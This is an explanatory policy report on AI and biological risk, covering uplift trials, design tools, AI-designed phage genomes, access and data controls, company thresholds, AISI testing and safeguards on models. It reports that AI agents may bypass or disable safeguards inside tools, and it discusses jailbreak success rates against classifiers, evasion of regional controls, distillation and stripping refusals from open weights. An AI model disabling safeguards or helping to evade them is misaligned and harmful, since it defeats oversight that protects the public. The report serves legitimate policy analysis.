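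The reanalysis is better at explaining why few people in the AI group succeeded than why the two groups did equally well. To explain the equal results, we would also need to know how often the internet-only group made the same mistakes. Hong and colleagues found that both groups requested the right materials at similar rates, but that measure turned out to be misleading. It may be relevant that the only one of the 22 steps where the AI group was behind was the end of this task.

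Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. This is a good reason to expect more uplift in a new trial, though testing a model on old questions doesn't show how well a beginner would do with it.

Users also got less help from the models than they could have. People in the AI group sent an average of 23 messages a day, but some hardly used the models, and 40 per cent never uploaded a photograph for advice. Yet heavier users were no more likely to complete the one task for which the researchers could test this. AISI reported that heavier users did better in its own studies. The difference could come from the tasks or the participants, but AISI hasn't published enough to tell.

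Beginners find it hard to judge how far to trust a model. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 83 per cent of people with AI tried to check its answers, and those who relied on the models more tended to score better. In the laboratory trial, some people trusted wrong advice. As models make fewer mistakes, following them without much thought becomes a better strategy, so uplift could grow even if users get no better at using them. Training may also help, and METR lists how to teach novices to get the most from new models among the open problems for future trials.

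Finally, question sets become less informative as models improve. Experts scored 44 per cent on AISI's biology troubleshooting questions. By 2025 the best models already scored almost 90 per cent higher than the experts, or roughly 83 per cent. Researchers call a test saturated when models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish a good model from a better one. Experts also tend to write these questions in precise technical language. A beginner would leave out details or ask about the wrong thing, so the score can overstate how much a model would help them.

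### Results for the newest models

A system card is a company's report on a new model's abilities, risks and safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) has separate sets of biology tests for two levels of danger, "High" and "Critical". Roughly, "High" covers helping novices to create known threats, and "Critical" includes helping experts to create new ones.

SecureBio independently tested OpenAI's main GPT-6.2 Astra model before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the model as highly capable in biology. It scored higher than earlier models on some tests and lower on others, with no distinct jump overall. This is mildly reassuring about the pace of change, but the earlier models were already strong. If some of the tests are near saturation, they could also miss a real improvement. SecureBio had four days with the model before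 giving OpenAI preliminary findings, and another two weeks before its final report.

OpenAI has also started to test for abilities closer to research. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several new tests. In one, the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Using unpublished results guards well against memorisation, but 21 is a small sample. A model that predicted 14 correctly would score 67 per cent, but its true rate could be anywhere from about 45 to 83 per cent.

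Another test simulates a long laboratory project and measures how much of it the model can run by itself, including recovering from mistakes. The simulated laboratory is well equipped and the organisms are harmless. OpenAI has not yet decided what score would be worrying, so it can use the result to track progress but not to decide whether a release is safe.

OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether a version without safeguards would suggest new biological threats in response to simple, open-ended requests. They found that it "shows weakness" at this and struggled to combine known ideas creatively. Two people's judgement is limited evidence, and they were simulating someone without specialised knowledge. A model also doesn't need to be creative to help somebody reproduce an existing threat.

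Companies still rely heavily on the cheaper kinds of test. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers its specialised life sciences model, includes question sets on laboratory procedures, troubleshooting and virology, and several tests of biological prediction.

Models do much worse on a newer test of practical judgement. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) has 20 tasks built from the private records of real drug discovery and genomics projects. In each task, the model is given everything the scientists knew at the time and must choose the next experiment. Graders compare its answer with the laboratory's actual decision on 20 to 22 points. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8 per cent of these points (interval 34 to 48 per cent) and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5 per cent (33 to 49 per cent). Three other models scored between 18 and 30 per cent.

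The scores are low partly because Reilly and colleagues reworked any task that a model passed easily. A model's choice may also have been good even when it differed from the laboratory's. Even so, the models interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, which is a plausible weakness for systems trained on a lot of scientific text but with little experience of running experiments. A one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge. A trained scientist could supply that hint but a beginner probably could not, so current models may be more useful to people who already have some skill.

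### What the null result shows now

The laboratory trial found no statistically significant effect from AI. It was too small to show that AI does not help beginners in the laboratory, although this null result is sometimes taken to mean that. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. They calculated that, at the rates they actually saw, the trial had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

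If AI doubled the odds, the trial would still have had a 64 per cent chance of a null result, compared with about 95 per cent if AI had no effect. A null result is therefore only one and a half times as likely if AI has no effect as if it doubles the odds, which is weak evidence against a doubling. It is three and a half times as likely if AI has no effect as if it triples the odds. The trial is moderately good evidence that AI did not have a very large effect in mid-2025, but it provides little evidence about smaller effects.

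If the success rate of people who attempt something dangerous doubled, the risk from that group would roughly double, even though most of them would still fail.

Researchers would need roughly 300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent. If costs grew in proportion to the number of participants, the trial would cost $7 million to $8 million. Giving people more time or choosing tasks that more of them can finish would probably be better, because a trial with more successes needs fewer participants. Researchers could also register progress through the steps as their main measure, instead of analysing it afterwards.

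The result also applies to the particular models that participants used, which were mostly ones such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks. The paper came out six months after the trial ended, and companies have released several generations of models since. The reanalysis gives a specific reason to think that newer models would help more. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do.

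In some ways, success was easier in the trial than it would be for an attacker. Participants had a working laboratory, the necessary materials and models without the usual safety filters, and they did not have to combine the tasks into one project. In other ways it was harder, because participants could not ask a person for help or study at home. The success rates are therefore a poor guide to how many people could do something dangerous. These conditions affect the comparison between the groups less, because both groups worked under almost the same rules.

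The biggest gap in the published laboratory trials is that they tested novices, while recent trials of written plans suggest that people with scientific training also gain a lot from language models. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). There are fewer trained people than novices, but they need less help to become dangerous. A trial with biology graduates would be more relevant to such cases, and its higher success rates should make an effect easier to detect.

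METR suggests that AI companies could jointly fund future trials or that government institutes could run them. AISI already runs such studies. If it published the success rates and numbers of participants, but not the task details, outsiders could see whether the 2025 result still holds.

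## What biological design tools add

Biological design tools can propose proteins and small genomes that have never existed, whereas language models mostly spread knowledge and skills that experts already have. Most design tools come from universities, and many are free to download, so safeguards meant for a few large AI companies often don't suit them.

### How the main kinds of tool work

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does.

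Structure prediction tools such as AlphaFold estimate the position of each atom in a protein from the order of its amino acids. They are trained partly on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that scientists have measured. It is the most widely used training source in Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a 2026 survey of the field. AlphaFold also compares versions of a protein from many species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein.

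Protein design works in the opposite direction. The user specifies a shape or a job, such as attaching to a particular site on another protein, and the tool proposes sequences that should achieve it. Trial and error would be hopeless, because even a fairly short protein of 100 amino acids has 20^100 possible sequences, or about 10^130, compared with roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. A good design tool can reduce these to a list short enough to test.

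Genome language models use similar methods to ordinary language models but learn from DNA, as *AI Generates Viral Genomes* explains. They predict each letter from the ones before it, and the probability of a whole sequence is the product of these predictions:

P(x₁…xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁)

A user can supply the start of a sequence and let the model continue it, or check how probable an existing sequence is. A mutation that makes a sequence much less probable is likely to damage the organism, because evolution has tended to weed out similar changes.

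| Kind of tool | What goes in | What comes out | What only an experiment can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure prediction | The order of a protein's amino acids | A likely shape, with a confidence score | Whether the protein takes that shape in a living cell, and what it does there |
| Protein design | A desired shape or job | Candidate sequences | Whether cells can make the protein, and whether it works |
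| Genome language model | A stretch of DNA | A continuation, or a score for how plausible the sequence is | Whether all the parts work together well enough for the organism to survive |

A smaller group of tools uses a pathogen's sequence to predict traits such as how easily it spreads or which drugs it resists. These tools are useful for public health. UKHSA has set up tools to study drug resistance in tuberculosis and to predict which bird flu strains might jump to people, according to the UK government.

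All these outputs are predictions based on past data, and they become less reliable the further a design is from anything in those data. A protein that looks right in a computer model may clump together, break down or interfere with something else in the cell. Predictions about human disease are also limited because few datasets link a pathogen's sequence to how well it spreads between people or how ill it makes them, and such data would be very hard to collect.

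### More attackers or worse attacks

Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, introduced the term "biological design tool" in 2023 to distinguish these systems from language models. He argued in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) that language models make existing capabilities available to more people, while design tools raise the "ceiling of harm", the most harm a skilled group could do.

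The two effects multiply. If language models tripled the number of successful attacks and design tools tripled the deaths from each one, expected deaths would rise ninefold.

Sandbrink had two main reasons for expecting worse attacks. Some biologists think evolution forces natural pathogens to trade off how easily they spread against how much harm they do, and a designer might be able to avoid that trade-off. Better design could also make biological weapons more predictable, and so more attractive to governments. The United States left the weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans because they had a short shelf life and might have harmed its own troops. Sandbrink also expected design tools to undermine controls based on known sequences, and they have since undermined DNA screening software.

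He called most of these risks speculative. The tools of 2023 could design only proteins with fairly simple functions, and he thought that designing a worse pathogen would still take a lot of skill, time and money. But he expected this to become easier as language models learned to operate design tools for their users.

AI agents, which are language models that can plan a task and use other software to carry it out, have started to operate biological tools. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a RAND report by Lee, Worland and colleagues from June 2026, tested seven agents. Many scored about 80 per cent on questions about which tool suits a given job, but all seven did worse when the question described a realistic project. The agents could also operate two real tools on simple tasks, but most were inconsistent, often because they mishandled data. Giving them more biological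 detail did not reliably help.

This is good evidence that design tools are becoming easier to use, but much weaker evidence about danger. No novices took part, so the tests did not measure uplift, and the researchers judged the agents' work on a computer rather than in a laboratory. The leading closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, often refused tasks involving dangerous viruses.

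The Belfer Center, a Harvard research institute, considers lower barriers the most immediate risk from AI in biology. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for leading AI companies, expects AI agents to also increase the maximum possible harm, because they could combine several tools and improve a design over many rounds (*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, 2026). The Forum gives less evidence for this than for lower barriers, and calls its concerns preliminary.

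Sandbrink's distinction between language models and biological design tools still describes well what each does alone, but it is becoming a poor guide to where safeguards belong. A novice would probably use a design tool through a language-model agent, so safeguards on language models also limit the misuse of design tools to some extent. They would do little to stop an expert who can run the tool directly.

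His claim about severity is much harder to test, because nobody can responsibly make a more dangerous pathogen to find out whether AI can design one. The closest evidence comes from viruses that infect only bacteria.

### The first AI-designed virus genomes

Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria. In September 2025 researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory in California, announced that they had used AI to write complete phage genomes, some of which worked. *Science* published the study in August 2026 as *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026).

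A genome is harder to design than a protein because its genes have to work together, and a single mutation can make it fail. McCarty reports in *AI-Designed Phages* that the Arc Institute had already used its Evo 2 model to design a yeast chromosome and small bacterial genomes, but that nobody had built them.

King and colleagues based their designs on ΦX174, a well-studied phage with a genome of about 5,400 letters. The Evo models and other software produced hundreds of candidates. According to CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society, the researchers made nearly 300 of them, and 16 (about 5 per cent) became working phages.

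Some of the 16 phages performed about as well as their natural relatives. Mixtures of them overcame resistance in two strains of *E. coli* that ΦX174-like phages could no longer infect (Drug Target Review, 2026). A comparable mixture of natural phages failed. The result is encouraging for medicine because phages might one day treat infections that antibiotics cannot. Simon Clarke, a microbiologist at the University of Reading, called the paper "very important" in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*.

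When he announced the work, King (2025) explained that the team chose phages because they are useful, safe and practical to test. The models were also not trained on data from viruses that infect plants or animals. Pappas points out in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* that these precautions were largely voluntary.

The new phages are more than 90 per cent similar to known ones. They could still differ from their closest relative at several hundred positions, so the models did more than copy. But the researchers started from a template that scientists have studied for decades, and they could quickly test each design by seeing whether it killed bacteria. There is no comparably quick or safe way to test whether a virus would spread between people. The study is therefore strong evidence that AI can help experts design a small working virus, but only weak evidence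 that it could help anyone design one capable of causing a pandemic.

Longer genomes should also be much harder to design. If every letter carries the same small chance of a fatal mistake, and 5 per cent of designs work at the length of ΦX174, then about one in 400 would work at twice that length and about one in 8,000 at three times. This estimate is crude, because some parts of a genome tolerate changes better than others and newer models may make fewer mistakes. But it shows why CAS thinks the main obstacle is now building and testing designs rather than computing them.

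Nobody knows how long that obstacle will last. Allison Berke, a researcher at RAND, told Pappas it is unclear whether the first signs of an ability to design viruses would be followed by full ability within a year, or even six months. It is also unclear whether a model would need data on a particular virus to recreate it, or could do so from more general data.

### How many tools cause concern

Most biological AI tools have little to do with viruses. The largest attempt to find the worrying ones is the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe published in September 2025. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how the researchers found 1,131 tools from 76 countries and sorted them into eight categories, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the prediction of pathogen traits. They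 scored 57 of the most advanced tools on their potential for misuse, their maturity and how easily people can get them.

| Result | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Red: action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: consider action case by case | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action needed | 29 | 51% |

More than 60 per cent of the red tools (at least eight of the 13) were open source. That is worrying, because nobody can recall a tool once people have copied it. However, availability counts towards a tool's score, so red tools would be more open than average even if openness were unrelated to capability.

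The 23 per cent covers only the 57 tools, which the researchers picked because they were advanced, so the share among all biological tools is probably much lower. If none of the others deserved a red rating, it would be about 1 per cent. A red rating means the researchers think somebody should examine the tool or add safeguards, not that it could produce a weapon.

The index will date quickly, because most of the 57 tools were less than 18 months old when the researchers assessed them. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a planned successor that will track new tools continuously. It will publish summaries but share the details only with trusted government users, and it will include a calculator that developers can use to estimate the risk of their own tools.

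Epoch AI's count, commissioned by Sentinel Bio, covers 1,196 biological AI models released since September 2024, including the leading language models. Only 3.2 per cent have any documented safeguard, and over half of those are leading language models. Among the other models, the share is 1.4 per cent. Epoch AI's percentages imply that this is about 17 models, and that the developers of about six of them left dangerous sequences out of the training data. Only 2.5 per cent of all the models have a documented risk assessment from before their release.

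The 1.4 per cent figure shows that safeguards are rare, but it exaggerates the problem. A tool that predicts how a cancer drug attaches to its target may not need any. Epoch AI also used language models to extract most of the information from papers. It checked by hand every case where the models reported a safeguard, but not every case where they found none, so it may have missed some. The percentage of high-risk tools that have safeguards would be more useful, but Epoch AI shares its safeguard data only on request.

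Both projects found a large and growing field. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) found that almost as many tools came out in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. But having more tools does not necessarily mean having more powerful ones. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *Announcing our expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025), found that biological models grew rapidly between 2017 and 2021 and that development then slowed.

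### Keeping dangerous data out of training

Governments could in principle slow the most powerful language models by restricting access to advanced chips, but this would not work well for biological tools. The largest biological training runs use about a hundredth of the computing power of the leading language models, and most use far less. Epoch AI thinks progress depends more on the amount and quality of data, which makes data a better target for controls.

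Some developers already leave dangerous data out of training. Evo 2's training data excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. The training data for the open version of ESM3, a protein model, also excludes many viral proteins.

The main objection to excluding data from training is that others can reverse it. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, somebody else can train it further on the missing data. In language models, data exclusions are much harder to undo than safeguards added later, but *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) says the method's durability in biological models was untested before its own experiments.

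A data exclusion that a skilled person can reverse may still stop people who lack the skill or don't want to make the effort. The Frontier Model Forum warns that AI agents could help with this step too, so the protection may weaken over time. The exclusion also protects less if the missing data are easy to find. Scientists have already published the genomes of many dangerous viruses, and governments can't undo that.

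Controls on new data look more promising. Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University, and his colleagues propose five levels of access to pathogen data, modelled on the safety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Most biological data would stay open, and the strictest rules would cover the data most likely to teach a model how to make a virus spread more easily, cause worse disease or resist treatment.

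Researchers can learn little from a virus's sequence alone about which changes would make it more dangerous. Experiments that measure those changes are slow and expensive, so fewer groups produce such data, and a funder or journal can set conditions before anyone publishes it. A tiered access system could therefore provide a lot of protection while restricting relatively few datasets. It would also make it harder to undo the exclusion of data from an AI model's training, because people could not easily get the excluded data. But somebody would have to decide which tier each result belongs in, often before anyone knew how useful it was for training AI.

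### Controlling who can use the tools

Developers can also keep a tool on their own servers and check who uses it. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes stricter checks for riskier tools, so that a harmless one could stay open while users of a powerful virus-prediction tool would have to show a legitimate purpose. The developer could also see how they used it.

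This would be a big change for the field, because only 3.8 per cent of the models in Epoch AI's database are available solely through a controlled connection to the developer's system. About 58 per cent have public code for running them, and 23 per cent have public weights.

Many scientists would object that openness is how they find errors, repeat each other's work and build new tools cheaply. About one in five models in the database is adapted from an earlier one, and 58 come from one family of protein models, ESM-2. Restrictions could also favour rich institutions, and Sandbrink himself warned that exclusive access could worsen inequality. The tools that cause concern are also often useful for defence. RAND recommended protecting biological tools and datasets in August 2026, and Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) noted that the same tools and datasets were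 behind some of the most exciting advances in medicine.

These are good arguments against restricting the whole field, but weaker ones against restricting a few tools. The Global Risk Index found that even among the most advanced tools, half needed no immediate action. If governments and developers concentrated on the 13 tools rated red and their successors, most biologists would notice little difference.

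A small academic team may publish a tool and then lose the student who built it. The team cannot be expected to check users' identities for the next ten years, and a safety team like those at leading AI companies would cost more than many academic projects. The obvious solution is a shared, publicly funded service that hosts risky tools and verifies users for many universities. Biologists already rely on shared databases, so the arrangement would be familiar, but it would need long-term funding and rules for users from other countries.

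Restrictions on individual tools would not be enough. According to the Frontier Model Forum, RAND researchers have found that AI agents may ignore, bypass or disable safeguards inside a tool. The Forum wants language model companies, tool developers and DNA suppliers to coordinate their safeguards. Its members make many of the agents, so they would have to do much of this work themselves.

### The UK guidance on genomic data

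The UK has started with data, but mostly human genetic data. The UK Government's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), published on 2 July, sets out how organisations that hold people's genetic data with government funding should decide who may use the data. It covers cyber security, staff vetting and requests from abroad. The government plans to review whether the guidance works and whether to make it law.

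The Health Research Authority (HRA), which oversees research ethics in the NHS, welcomed the guidance. In *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), it explains that it relies on secure data environments, where researchers analyse data without taking copies away. It also follows the Five Safes, an approach that covers the people, project, setting, data and the results that researchers may take out.

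UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health data on half a million volunteers, is an example of why it matters to set such rules early. In 2024 it stopped letting researchers download data on individuals and moved their work to its own platform. Many groups still hold copies from before the change. An oversight report recommended removing those copies and automatically blocking new downloads (Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations*).

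The guidance protects privacy and makes it harder for hostile states to collect British genetic data. It might also reduce the risk of weapons aimed at particular populations, a possibility Sandbrink mentioned, but this danger is among the most speculative. The guidance does little about the more immediate concern that someone could train a model to design or modify a virus, because training such a model would mainly require data on viruses. The government's latest progress report mentions no equivalent guidance for pathogen data.

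Research funding policy fills part of the gap. UKRI's *Statement on research with potential misuse risk* lists unrestricted access to predictive technology as a risk, along with the sharing of data on dangerous sequences. The statement covers the university groups that make most biological tools, at least in Britain, but relies on them to declare any risk of misuse.

The United States and China produce most of the world's biological AI models, and the UK is one of several much smaller contributors. British rules for developers would therefore cover only a few of the tools that people in Britain can download. Ministers have more control over new data that British taxpayers pay for. Before scientists begin an experiment to measure what makes a pathogen more dangerous, UKRI could require them to agree on who will be able to see the results.

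## Limiting misuse of AI models

Most people use leading language models on the developers' servers. A developer can decide what goes into the training data, who can open an account and which answers reach the user, and can tighten its rules after release. A university that has published a biological design tool for anyone to download has much less control. No UK law sets out how developers should use their control to prevent biological misuse specifically. Developers follow their own policies, and AISI tests some of the resulting safeguards by agreement with them.

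### Thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards

Strict safeguards cost money and get in the way of honest scientists, so companies reserve them for models that reach a "capability threshold". This is a written description of the abilities that would make ordinary precautions inadequate.

| Company | Main threshold for biological risk | First treated as reached |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | May 2025, Claude Opus 4 |
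| OpenAI ("High") | The model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 | July 2025, ChatGPT agent |
| Google DeepMind | The model gives people with low to medium resources enough help to increase expected harm on a severe scale | Early warning level only: August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |

*CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's model card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the company's definition. OpenAI's definition is in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, and Google DeepMind's is in its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

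All three companies acted before they had proof that their models met the threshold. Anthropic could no longer rule it out for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI said much the same about ChatGPT agent. Google DeepMind's alert meant that its model was close enough to the threshold to need precautions. The dates therefore show when the companies stopped being confident that their models fell short, not when a model first helped somebody to build a weapon.

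Anthropic was later more definite, judging that Mythos Preview had probably crossed the threshold, though it called the risk of catastrophe "very low but not negligible". These judgements are compatible because the threshold describes what the model could do for a willing user, while the risk also depends on the safeguards and how many people would try.

OpenAI's comparison with a fixed year, 2021, avoids a problem in most studies of uplift, which compare a model with the internet as it is now. By that standard, each company could truthfully say that its new model added little to what its rivals already offered, even while the total help available to an attacker kept growing.

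Anthropic and OpenAI also have a higher threshold for help with new kinds of weapon. OpenAI's "Critical" level includes a model that could use laboratory equipment to complete the whole process without human involvement. Anthropic revised its higher threshold in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern".

Companies can change their promises as well as their thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. In February, Anthropic (2026) introduced a third version, which it called a "voluntary framework", and dropped its unilateral promise to stop if protections were inadequate. It had revised the policy four more times by 8 July, when the current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect.

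Frequent revision makes some sense when models change this quickly, and the current text provides for external review of the company's risk reports. But a government can't safely base its plans on a threshold that a company might move before its next release.

### Testing before release and AISI's role

Developers can start limiting misuse during training, by leaving dangerous material out of the data and teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests. Before release, they need to test a version without safeguards to find out how much the model could help an attacker, and therefore whether it has reached a threshold. They also need skilled testers to try to defeat the safeguards on the finished version. Finally, developers must protect the model's weights, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the company's checks.

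AISI can test a model's abilities and safeguards only because companies let it. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should be able to test their models before release. AISI has since signed memorandums of understanding with several of them, which are not legally binding but allow the companies to share unreleased models, unpublished technical information and research. For tests of its biological safeguards in 2025, OpenAI gave AISI prototypes, details of how its monitoring worked, and versions of models with some protections removed.

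AISI's testing finds that safeguards are improving but still imperfect.

When AISI finds a serious weakness in a model, it can tell the company and other parts of government, but it cannot block the model's release. It has no legal right to access models or to a minimum testing period. It also does not certify models as safe, which at least prevents companies from presenting a test as official approval.

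Because the arrangement is voluntary, companies may show AISI things that they would hide from a regulator with the power to fine them, and testers who know how a safeguard works can find its faults faster. But AISI depends on the goodwill of the companies it examines, so it has a reason to avoid annoying them. If a company stopped cooperating just before releasing a dangerous model, AISI could not make it resume.

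In October 2026 the government added £120 million to AISI's funding. This should pay for more staff, computing power and studies, perhaps including the slow laboratory trials that companies have rarely funded. It gives AISI no new powers. The government also plans to publish a second edition of AISI's trends report by July 2027, which would again assess what leading models can do in biology. More frequent publication would be useful because models improve so fast.

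### Checks while people use a model

The best-known safeguard is refusal, in which the model declines to answer. Developers also use classifiers, separate AI systems that scan requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous. A classifier can catch an answer that the main model should have refused to give, and developers can update the classifier without retraining the main model.

Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers*, published in early 2025, tested this approach. Classifiers reduced the success rate of 10,000 artificial attempts to get past the safeguards from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. They also increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and required almost 24 per cent more computing power. These drawbacks are modest for a company trying to prevent a catastrophe, but biologists probably receive a disproportionate share of the extra refusals,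 because their questions look most like an attacker's.

A low success rate per attempt is less reassuring if somebody can keep trying. If each attempt had a 5 per cent chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. If a company closed the account after three attempts, the chance would fall to about 14 per cent, as long as the person could not open another account. Real attempts would not be independent, but the calculation shows why companies need to notice repeated attempts and stop them.

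A team at Anthropic looks for patterns that a single conversation might not reveal. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how staff follow up leads from automated tools, intelligence partners and public sources. They work out what the user was doing and, where they can, who the user was. They then ban the accounts and use what they learn to improve the safeguards.

Account checks make a ban harder to evade. Companies can ask for proof of identity, refuse customers in certain countries and look for accounts controlled by the same person or group. But strict checks on everyone would exclude many people who only want help with an essay, so it makes more sense to require them only for access to help with advanced biology.

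Under trusted access, a company checks a scientist's identity, employer and purpose, then lifts some of the model's restrictions for them. Vaccine developers could then get answers that the public version blocks. Anthropic's safeguards for Mythos Preview included controls on who could be exempted from its classifiers, and OpenAI said in June 2025 that it was working on access for vetted institutions.

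Such schemes are necessary if general safeguards are to be strict, because scientists would otherwise constantly press companies to relax the safeguards. However, vetting an institution does not establish what each of its employees intends. The FBI blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on a scientist who worked for the US Army, which would probably pass any company's checks. Companies should therefore keep monitoring people after approving them, though scientists with commercial secrets may object. Small laboratories and universities in poorer countries could also struggle to prove that they qualify.

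### Five cases of concern

The fullest public account of suspected biological misuse is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). It covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, from cyber attacks to fraud. The 154-page report includes five biological case studies (Fox Business, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, 2026), some of which have links to Iran.

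McPhillips, writing for CNN, reported that the users had evaded controls that block Claude in certain regions and had tried to hide the purpose of their research. Some of the work involved infectious diseases, some involved toxins, and some may have been gain-of-function research. In one 30-day period, Anthropic also identified about 35 separate research efforts with potentially concerning activity.

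Anthropic said that the research in these cases *could* support the development of biological weapons. It did not say that anybody had made a weapon or was definitely trying to. Engadget's headline, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, goes further than the evidence. The article itself explains that vaccine research can look a lot like weapons research, and that Anthropic chose to be overly cautious because a mistake could be so serious. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, said that nobody announces a plan to build a weapon.

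Andrew Weber, a senior fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks who reviewed the report before its release, was more alarmed. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reported that he called the findings "chilling examples" of state-sponsored activity. His view deserves weight because he saw the report early and knows the field, but outsiders would need the full conversations to judge whether the explanation is alarming or innocent. Publishing the conversations could help other attackers, so the best compromise is probably to give independent reviewers confidential access.

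The cases are also weak evidence of how common misuse is. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel examples it had found, and described them as atypical. It could not count people who went undetected or who used another company's model.

All the biological cases involved the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not its Fable or Mythos-class ones. The newest models have stronger safeguards against dual-use biological research (WDBO carried the company's announcement), so this may suggest that the safeguards work. But some of the newer models were available for only part of the period, and misuse of them may have been harder to spot.

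### MI5's assessment

In his annual speech on 13 October 2026, MI5 director general Ken McCallum said his greatest concern about the misuse of AI was that terrorists might develop biological weapons or even create new pathogens, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026).

MI5 had already caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack, but McCallum presented biological misuse as a danger that had not yet materialised (Constantin (2026), in *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*). He did not claim that MI5 had disrupted an AI-assisted biological plot, and gave no estimate of how likely one was. A House of Lords committee linked the word "supercharging" to biological weapons, but in Reuters' summary McCallum used it about the contest between cyber attackers and defenders.

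McCallum also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5, with experts from AISI, the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre. It is MI5's third such centre, after ones for terrorism and state threats. He wanted it to "separate the bluster from the realities" and to give government a single assessment instead of competing departmental ones.

The centre could fill a gap in British policy. An estimate of risk needs both AISI's knowledge of what models can do and MI5's greater knowledge of who might want to misuse them. If everyone relies on a single assessment, they may all make the same mistake, so the centre should record disagreements among its experts as well as the agreed view.

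McCallum emphasised terrorists, whereas Anthropic's cases involved scientists and suspected state links. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London thinks states and well-resourced groups are the more immediate concern. As Constantin reported, she argues that AI amplifies existing expertise but doesn't replace it, and that know-how, materials, equipment and delivery are still major barriers.

The evidence so far fits Lentzos's view better, but monitoring may be more likely to detect people doing sustained research than someone who asks a few questions and gives up. The difference matters because refusing basic questions mainly stops novices. A trained scientist already knows the answers and will ask for help with something specific that looks legitimate, so companies need to check who is asking and look at the whole project.

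### Models anyone can download

Nearly all these safeguards disappear when a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run this "open-weight" model privately. The developer cannot see what people ask, close their accounts or withdraw the model, and a skilled user can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests.

AISI's December 2025 trends report put the gap between the best closed and open models at roughly four to eight months. Anthropic and OpenAI first applied their strictest biological safeguards between May and July 2025. If the gap was similar in biology, equally capable open models would have appeared between September 2025 and March 2026. Somebody who couldn't get past the safeguards on those 2025 models may therefore have been able to download a similar model for most of 2026. This estimate is rough because the gap was measured with general tests,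 and a model can be better at computing than at biology.

Safeguards on closed models still have value because the best models are the most useful to an attacker, and even a delay of a few months gives governments and DNA suppliers time to prepare. Both should prepare as though the same abilities will soon be available without safeguards.

Another way to lose control is distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. The new model can have some of the original's abilities without its safeguards. The only misuse in Anthropic's report that involved its Fable or Mythos-class models was one case of illicit distillation.

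Supporters of open-weight models point out that researchers can study them freely, hospitals can run them without sending patient data to a foreign company, and small firms do not have to depend on a few large ones. People who work to protect public health also benefit. Open models also let independent researchers find safety problems that a developer missed or concealed. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government monitor the risks.

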